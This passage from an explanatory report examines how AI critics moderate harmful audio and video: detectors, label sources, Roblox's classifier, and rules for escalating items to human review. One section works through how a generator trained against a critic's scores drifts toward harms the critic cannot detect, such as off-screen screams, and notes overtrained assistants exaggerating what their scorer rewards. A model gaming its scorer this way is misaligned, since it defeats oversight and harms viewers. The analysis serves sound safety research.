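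For the synthetic clips, GPT-4o wrote sentences that suggested horror, sarcasm or sexual tension without explicit words. Speech software then read them in character voices chosen to suit the material. Two experts labelled all the clips, real and synthetic, and reached a kappa of 0.82 before they discussed their disagreements, which is high agreement about tone. But Ba and colleagues call this step "proofreading", so the experts may have seen proposed labels. If so, the kappa probably overstates how well they would agree unaided.

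Only about 3% of the harmful real recordings are harmful by delivery alone. This is a poor estimate of how common such harm is, because audio models, which often miss tone, chose the candidates. In the collection, the only harms conveyed by delivery alone are sarcasm, horror and sexual content, so it has nothing like the whispered remark about the bus.

#### The two-headed detector

Ba and colleagues trained a detector called ToxiAlert on 22,787 of the clips. It uses an existing speech encoder, Wav2Vec 2.0, to feed two small classifiers, or "heads". The source head estimates separately how likely the words and the delivery are to be harmful. The category head labels the clip as "safe" or as one of seven kinds of harm.

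The researchers trained the source head first, then the category head, and finally both together. In the last stage, the training minimised a weighted sum of the two heads' errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{category}}$$

The category therefore counted four times as much as the source. Each training batch contained the same number of clips from every category, so that the detector would learn the rare ones too.

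| Model | Accuracy: category | Accuracy: harmful or harmless | F1: harm in the words | F1: harm in the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiAlert | 80% | 86% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 62% | 65% | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.04 |

GPT-4o almost never judged a clip's delivery to be harmful. It was still right about the delivery in 71.5% of clips, because the delivery is harmless in about that share of them.

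The comparison gives ToxiAlert an advantage because it was the only model in the table trained on clips from the same collection. When Ba and colleagues trained the older DeToxy detector on those clips, it separated harmful from harmless clips with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for ToxiAlert. Most of ToxiAlert's lead on this task therefore seems to come from its training data, although its second head adds information about where the harm lies.

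### Do synthetic voices make the task easier?

On clips that are harmful by delivery alone, ToxiAlert's accuracy is almost the same as the share of synthetic clips in each category:

| Category | ToxiAlert's accuracy | Share of these clips that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Horror | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Sexual content | 98.1% | 98.6% |

If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, a detector that recognised every synthetic clip and missed every real one would score nearly the same as ToxiAlert. The scores therefore don't show whether ToxiAlert works on real voices. The test set probably contains only about 64 real clips of this kind, and Ba and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

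The synthetic clips may also contain shortcuts. A detector can't flag every artificial voice, because half the clips are harmless, but it could learn to recognise the characters chosen for the harmful ones. It could also use the words, because GPT-4o wrote the harmful clips to suggest dread or innuendo and the harmless ones from neutral prompts. The comparison doesn't include a detector trained only on the transcripts, which would show how well the words alone identify harmful clips. Miller and colleagues' design is better in this respect because both versions have the same words.

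Miller and colleagues also repeated their one-sentence test with recordings by human actors. Each model's success rate was nearly the same as before, so synthetic speech doesn't seem to distort results for general models. The finding may not apply to a detector trained on synthetic voices. They had preferred synthetic speech because the actors often failed to express the emotion clearly, which suggests that real voices are harder to judge.

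Ba and colleagues tested a version of ToxiAlert on real speech from DeToxy, where the harm is mainly in the words. It caught 81% of the toxic clips. Judging by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless clips), it also wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o caught only 49% of the toxic clips but wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones.

### Why spoken requests are an easy test

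A critic can get an almost perfect score on harmful audio without using the tone at all. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, report these F1 scores for their guardrail model and for a general model without safety training:

| Test set | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, spoken version | 100% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 99.95% | 99.8% |
| MuTox | 45% | 35% |

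AdvBench began as a collection of written requests for harmful help. If a voice reads out a request for bomb-making instructions, the transcript is enough to identify the harm, so detecting it doesn't show that a model can hear harm that is not in the words. The 90% average recall on audio in Omni-UBench doesn't show this either, and one critic in that test also flagged every silent recording.

MuTox contains real speech, and both models did far worse on it, even though GuardReasoner-Omni's training data included MuTox clips. The low scores are partly due to the dataset itself, because its clips are short and lack context, and people often disagreed about them. Still, a developer who saw only the first two rows would badly overestimate how well either model could moderate a voice chat.

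A simple check is to give a good text critic the transcripts of the same clips. If the text critic does as well as the audio critic, the test doesn't show that the audio critic uses anything beyond the words.

### Roblox's voice classifier

The gaming platform Roblox has run an automated critic directly on the audio of live voice chat since 2024. It chose this design mainly because transcribing every conversation would have been too slow and expensive. But the critic's first training labels came from transcripts.

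Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains how the company made them. Software split the voice chats at silences and transcribed each piece, and the company's existing text filter labelled the transcript. Roblox then trained an audio model to predict those labels from the sound. The text filter had learned from human labels, and moderators labelled the audio clips for the final test. On English clips with many violations, the audio model's area under the precision-recall curve was over 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

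This method trains a model to detect harm from words. The sneering "You're a genius" would go into the training data as harmless, and the filter would not flag a wordless scream. Roblox notes in the 2024 post that a moderation decision can depend on volume and tone.

A year later, Roblox acknowledged in *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) that labels made from transcripts miss some nuances of voice chat. For the second version, the company trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and then fine-tuned it on human labels. Recall on English voice chat rose from 31% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Roblox also changed the model's architecture and used more data, so the human labels may account for only part of the gain.

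The model also has a separate head for labels made under older rules, so it can learn from old clips without applying the old policy. This means people don't have to relabel those clips every time the rules change.

Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) describes the third version, which used 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people. Listening to the machine-labelled speech once would take 130 annotators a year, at 1,920 hours each. Across 30 languages, weighted by how much people speak them on Roblox, the model catches 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the figures Roblox published with the model, recall ranges from about 30% in Czech to 75% in Polish, and is 68% in English.

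A false-positive rate of 1% is still high for live chat. The system handles up to 10,000 requests per second, most of them harmless, so at peak load that rate would produce nearly 100 false flags per second. Precision in the English test was 68.5%, which implies that about 3% of the test clips were abusive. If only one live clip in 400 were abusive, precision would fall to about 15%. Roblox said in 2024 that it used more conservative thresholds when it first sent users warnings. Such thresholds reduce false alarms but let more abuse through.

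Roblox claims that its system is more accurate than human moderators, but gives no figures for the comparison in its posts. It also says that abuse reports per hour of speech in the United States fell by more than half after it introduced the first version of the system and its warnings. That is encouraging, though other changes on the platform could have contributed.

The third version has a "disruptive audio" category, which probably depends less on words than the other seven do. Roblox excluded that category from the published evaluation, so the 61% recall doesn't measure how well the model recognises a scream.

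## Can labels made by models replace human ones in training data?

Roblox took most of its training labels from a model and used a smaller set of human labels to correct the result. Constitutional AI, which dealt with text, went further and took every harmlessness label from a model. Among video datasets, people labelled every pair of clips in SafeSora, while models labelled the videos in SafeWatch-Bench and people checked samples.

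### SafeSora: people compare every pair

Dai, Chen and colleagues, in *SAFESORA*, collected 14,711 prompts for text-to-video models, about 45% of them from real users. Almost half of the prompts could lead to a harmful video. Several video generators turned the prompts into 57,333 clips, and crowdworkers compared 51,691 pairs of clips made from the same prompt. For each pair, a crowdworker gave four kinds of answer:

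1. which clip did better on each of four points (following the prompt, correct shapes and movements, information, and looks);
2. which clip was more helpful overall;
3. which of 12 kinds of harm, if any, each clip showed when taken together with its prompt;
4. which clip was safer.

The researchers collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety because the two often conflict. If someone asks for a gory clip, the gorier of two clips follows the prompt better but is less safe. Among prompts that invited harm, 53% of the helpfulness choices contradicted the safety choices. A quality-control department reviewed the crowdworkers' answers, and the researchers spot-checked 20% of each batch. About 24% of the clips had at least one harm label.

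A moderation model trained on these labels matched people's verdicts 83% of the time. If that figure measures agreement on whether a clip was safe or unsafe, the result is modest, because a model that called every clip safe would match about 76% of the verdicts. Two other models were trained to predict which clip in a pair people would choose, where guessing gives 50%. They were right 72% of the time about which clip was safer and 65% about which was more helpful.

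Dai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could have done the crowdworkers' job from a few frames of each clip. It agreed well with them on harm, perhaps because a single frame is enough to decide most of those labels. It agreed poorly on the comparisons, and its agreement fell towards chance as it received more frames. The model could take at most ten images and no video file, so a current model might do much better. The result still suggests that developers should assess separately whether a model can produce each kind of label.

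### SafeWatch-Bench: models propose, discuss and rule

Crowdworkers could not have labelled SafeWatch-Bench in the same way. It has about two million videos, and even if they averaged only thirty seconds, playing each one once would take nearly 17,000 hours. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEWATCH*, gave the work to a group of models, which go through each video one event at a time:

1. One model proposes a label and an explanation, based on a written policy with six categories of harm.
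2. The other models take turns to support or oppose the proposal and give their reasons.
3. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, judges whether most of them agree. If they don't, it rewrites the proposal and starts another round.
4. Once they agree, the label goes into a memory that the models use when they label the next event.
5. After a whole batch, people check a sample and decide whether the models must label the batch again.

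The last step protects against batches with many wrong labels, but it is weak against rare mistakes. Suppose a batch has 1,000 videos, of which 50 are harmful, and the models label 12 of those 50 as safe. Someone who checks 100 videos at random has a 28% chance of seeing none of the 12. Usually they will find one or two and correctly conclude that about 99% of the labels are right, even though the models missed about a quarter of the harmful videos.

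Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter guardrail model, also called SafeWatch, on the result. The table gives its accuracy next to GPT-4o's and that of InternVL2-8B, the general model from which they built it:

| Test | SafeWatch | GPT-4o | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-Bench, real videos | 73% | 43% | 29% |
| SafeWatch-Bench, labels without an explanation | 91% | 82% | – |
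| XD-Violence | 94% | 92% | 23% |
| UCF-Crime | 96% | 89% | 16% |
| LSPD (sexual content) | 94% | 74% | 52% |
| Fake Video Corpus (misinformation) | 80% | 44% | 24% |

The first row, where model-made labels lead by 29 points, is the weakest evidence in the table. The same procedure produced the training labels and the reference labels, so a student that copies the procedure's mistakes gets credit for them. The lead also depends on the answer format, and shrinks to 9 points when the models only have to give labels.

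The last four rows are more convincing because their reference labels come from other datasets. SafeWatch did far better than its base model on all four, although some of the gain may come from changes to the model's design. SafeWatch-Bench also took some of its videos from existing datasets, so the model may have seen similar material before. These results suggest that model-made labels can train a useful critic for these categories. However, the categories are mostly ones that a frame can show, and SafeWatch receives only sampled frames and the policy, so it would miss speech such as "go on, fly" from behind the camera.

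These results don't show whether people's labels would have worked better, because neither team ran the experiment needed to find out. It would involve having people and a model each label the same videos, training a copy of another model on each set of labels, and scoring both copies against a third set labelled by careful annotators.

### OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni: existing verdicts, new reasons

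Developers can also keep existing verdicts and have a large "teacher" model write only the reasons, which a smaller "student" model learns from.

For OmniGuard, Zhu and colleagues gathered items already labelled with a verdict and categories of harm. A teacher model received each item with its labels and wrote a critique explaining them. The teacher was Qwen3-VL-235B for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B for speech. The student model then learned to produce the verdict, categories and critique from the item alone.

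People had supplied most of the video verdicts, since 51,588 of the 60,340 training videos came from SafeSora. Training on verdicts produced most of the improvement. On video, verdicts alone raised the average F1 from about 66% to 80%, and adding the critiques raised it to 81%. On audio, verdicts alone raised it from 55% to 64%, and adding the critiques raised it to 66%. The critiques mattered more for requests that paired text with a video or a recording. On these, the student was less accurate than the untrained model after training on verdicts alone, but more accurate than it when the training included critiques.

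For GuardReasoner-Omni, a different team, also led by a Zhu, took more care over the reasons behind the verdicts. They assembled a training set of 181,000 labelled items, including some from both SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench, so it mixes verdicts from people and from models. They gave the teacher model the correct verdict and told it to write out the steps leading there without mentioning that it had been given the answer. A second model audited the steps for logic and completeness, and the teacher corrected any problems. Software checked that the final verdict matched the label. The researchers discarded an item after three failed attempts.

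In a second stage, the student answered each training item eight times. The researchers kept only the items it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and rewarded the student for matching the label.

### What a student can inherit

A teacher model that is given a label will produce a justification for it, even if the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator missed the dare in the rooftop clip and labelled it safe. The teacher might then write that two friends are talking and one briefly stands on a ledge, which is true and reads well. The auditing model receives the same wrong label, so it has no basis for flagging the error. The student learns both the mistake and the justification, and a moderator who later reads such a justification may find it harder to doubt than a bare "safe" label.

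A label can also be right when the teacher model can't detect the evidence for it. Kimi-Audio-7B reached an F1 of only 37.5% when judging the MuTox speech clips itself, yet it had to explain the verdicts on thousands of such clips for OmniGuard's training data. If a clip is toxic because of a sneer that the model misses, it has to base its explanation on something else, most likely the words. OmniGuard still outscored its teacher on MuTox, at 43.7%, which is possible because the verdicts came from human listeners, but its explanations have no source independent of the teacher.

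Labels can also become misleading when a developer reuses them in new training data. SafeSora's crowdworkers judged each clip together with its prompt, because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a clip that looks harmless alone can be harmful as an answer to its prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe using the clips and their safety labels for OmniGuard. If they left out the prompts, some harmless-looking clips are labelled "unsafe" because of a prompt the student never sees. Speech has a similar problem. For 10,000 of OmniGuard's 23,617 audio items, a synthetic voice read out written prompts and the labels came from the text, so those items can only teach the student about harm in the words.

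GuardReasoner-Omni's training discards items that the teacher model can't explain satisfactorily, and its second stage skips items that the student model gets wrong all eight times. Both rules usefully remove wrongly labelled items, but they also remove items whose harm lies in something the models can't detect. A critic for tone or brief events would most need to learn from those items.

As with extra annotators, adding more models to the discussion helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine models each mislabel 20% of clips, and all nine share half of those errors because they miss the same cue, the majority will mislabel at least 10% of clips, however many similar models the developer adds. ToxiAlert-Bench faced the same limit. People relabeled a clip when two audio models disagreed, but a mistake that both models made got only a brief check.

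### Filtering and training

The same critic can be good enough for one job and not for another. Take 10,000 clips, of which 5% are harmful, and a critic with a false-positive rate of 5%. The table compares a recall of 0.76 with one of 0.42, the average that Omni-UBench found for requests written in a video:

| | Recall 0.76 | Recall 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips caught | 380 | 210 |
| Harmful clips passed | 120 | 290 |
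| Harmless clips flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Share of the passed clips that are harmful | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of the flagged clips that are harmless | 56% | 69% |

If the developer uses the critics to filter clips before training a video generator on them, the better critic cuts the share of harmful clips from 5% to 1.3%. It also removes 475 harmless clips, which the developer can probably spare. The worse critic still removes two fifths of the harmful clips. Each mistake affects only one clip, and a second filter with different weaknesses could catch some of the harmful clips the first missed.

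Suppose the developer uses the same verdicts as labels to train a new critic. Even with the better critic's verdicts, more than half of the examples labeled harmful are harmless, and 24% of the harmful clips are labeled safe. If these mistakes were random, much of the noise could average out with enough data. But if the 120 missed clips are mostly whispered threats and off-screen violence, the new critic will learn that such clips are safe and repeat the mistake on new ones.

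A developer can reduce the damage from wrong labels by keeping only those the critic assigns the highest confidence. This works better for false alarms than for missed harm, because a critic that can't detect a whisper may label the clip harmless with high confidence.

### A generator that learns what the critic misses

The risk grows when a developer uses a critic's scores to reward a generator, because the generator's output then changes in response. Dai and colleagues used a method called best-of-N, in which the generator makes several clips for each prompt, scoring models rank them by a combined score for helpfulness and safety, and the developer fine-tunes the generator on the top-ranked clip.

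Imagine prompts that ask for violence, and a critic that judges only the picture. At first, 60% of the generator's clips show the violence, 5% keep it off screen with audible screams, and 35% are harmless but ignore the prompt. The critic penalises the first kind. The second kind follows the prompt and escapes the penalty, so it wins whenever it appears among the candidates. With eight candidates, that happens in 34% of cases (1 − 0.95⁸). If the generator then reproduces the winners in proportion, its output develops as follows:

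| Kind of clip | At first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in the picture (critic catches it) | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| Violence only in the sound (critic misses it) | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| Harmless, but ignores the prompt | 35% | 65% | 4% |

After one round, the critic's recall on the generator's harmful clips has fallen from 92% to about 5%, even though the critic hasn't changed. A developer who tracked only the share of flagged clips would see it drop from 60% to almost nothing and might conclude that the training had worked. Real fine-tuning changes a generator much less per round and can't select a kind of clip that the generator never produces, but the critic's recall would still fall.

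The SafeSora experiments give partial evidence from real video models. After best-of-N training, the clips scored clearly higher on helpfulness but changed little on safety. Including safety in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee safer clips, though this result doesn't prove that the models drifted towards harms the scorers missed. The scoring models had also learned from human choices, so human labels alone don't prevent the problem. Constitutional AI's overtrained assistants, which became harsh and repeated stock reassurances, are a clearer case of models exaggerating what their scorer rewarded, but they produced only text.

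Dai and colleagues also found that VideoCrafter1 produced fewer harmful clips than its successor, VideoCrafter2, when given prompts designed to draw out harm. When they watched the clips, they saw that this was mostly because the older model failed to depict what the prompts asked for. A chatbot can decline such a request and explain why, but a video generator has no obvious way to refuse. A safety reward may therefore favour clips that don't match the prompt, while the helpfulness reward favours clips that do.

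### When to send an item to a person

If neither people nor models should label everything, the developer needs a rule for dividing the work. Let p be the chance that the model's verdict is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of having a person review the item. Trusting the model costs pE on average. A review costs R, assuming that the reviewer is always right. The developer should therefore send the item to a person when

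$$pE > R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{E}$$

At 65 cents per review, the price in the Zefr study, an error that costs 10 dollars justifies a review when the chance of error exceeds 6.5%. If the error costs one dollar, the threshold is 65%. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability h, a review is justified when (p − h)E > R, where p is the chance that the model's label is wrong, E is the cost of an error and R is the price of a review. A missed threat can cost far more than a wrongly flagged wine tasting, so E should differ for each kind of error. For training data, E should also be higher for rare kinds of harm, because the model being trained has few other examples to offset a wrong label.

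The difficult part is estimating p. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to do this. It combined the moderating model's answer (yes, no, or that the evidence or policy was inconclusive) with the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible answers and its stated confidence. The researchers tested the classifier with nine models, on text and on Zefr's 1,500 videos.

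The classifier ranked a correct verdict above a wrong one 86 to 93% of the time on text, depending on the model, but only 66 to 89% of the time on the videos. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own signals therefore predict their mistakes less accurately on video, where a developer would most like to save on human review.

The savings are less certain than the published figures suggest. Each video test had about 300 items, and the model was wrong on 45 of them. Trusting every verdict would cost 42 dollars, or about 93 cents per error. A review costs about 64% of that, or 60 cents. Bachar and colleagues report that their rule cut the cost to 22 dollars for GPT-4o-mini, but it sent 80 videos to reviewers, which alone would cost about 48 dollars.

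The discrepancy comes from their cost formula, which credits each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the bill, as it should, and then subtracts the 93 cents as well. The effect is to halve the threshold, so that a review looks worthwhile at a 32% chance of error instead of 64%. Working backwards from the published totals gives roughly these results:

| Model | Videos sent to people | Errors caught, out of 45 | Published cost | Cost with each caught error counted once |
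|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, trusting every verdict | 0 | 0 | $42 | $42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 36 | $22 | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 19 | $29 | $47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 7 | $40 | $47 |

By this calculation, escalation loses money in all three cases. The loss reflects the low price assumed for an error more than the classifier's performance, since the classifier found 36 of GPT-4o-mini's 45 errors while sending only 27% of the videos to people. Bachar and colleagues based the price on customers lost to the company, and harm to viewers would usually justify a much higher one. For GPT-4o-mini, escalation saves money once an error costs more than about 1.30 dollars. At 5 dollars per error, it would cut the total cost from 225 dollars to about 93.

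### Confident errors and the random sample

In the bottom row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 45 errors, and the classifier sent only about seven of them to a person. The rest looked like verdicts the developer could trust. A rule based on p works only if the estimate of p rises when the model is wrong. It may not rise when a critic has no sign that evidence is missing, as when it reads only the transcript of "You're a genius".

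Asking the model to reason first may make this worse. Bachar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so they left it out of their results. A second critic helps when it fails on different clips from the first. If both work from frames or transcripts, they will make the same mistakes on the sneer and the off-screen scream, and their agreement will look like evidence that the labels are right.

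The classifier also needed human labels. It learned to predict errors by training on around 800 videos with known correct verdicts, and Bachar and colleagues list the cost of such labels as one of the method's limitations.

The developer has to draw a random sample from the items the system would otherwise accept and have people label it. Suppose that out of 10,000 clips, the rule sends 2,000 to reviewers and accepts the model's "safe" verdict on the other 8,000. Annotators then play 500 of those 8,000 in full, with sound, and find ten harmful ones. That rate of 2% implies about 160 harmful clips among the 8,000, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 90 to 290. If the annotators had found none, the true number could still be close to 50.

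At 65 cents per judgement, having each of the 500 clips carefully judged once costs 325 dollars. The annotators shouldn't know the model's verdict, since it could influence theirs. The ten clips they find are worth studying one by one. If seven of them are whispered threats, the developer knows to collect more clips of that kind and label them by hand for the next round of training. The estimate holds only for the kind of material in the sample, so the developer needs a new one whenever the uploads change and after every round in which the critic's scores were used to train a generator.
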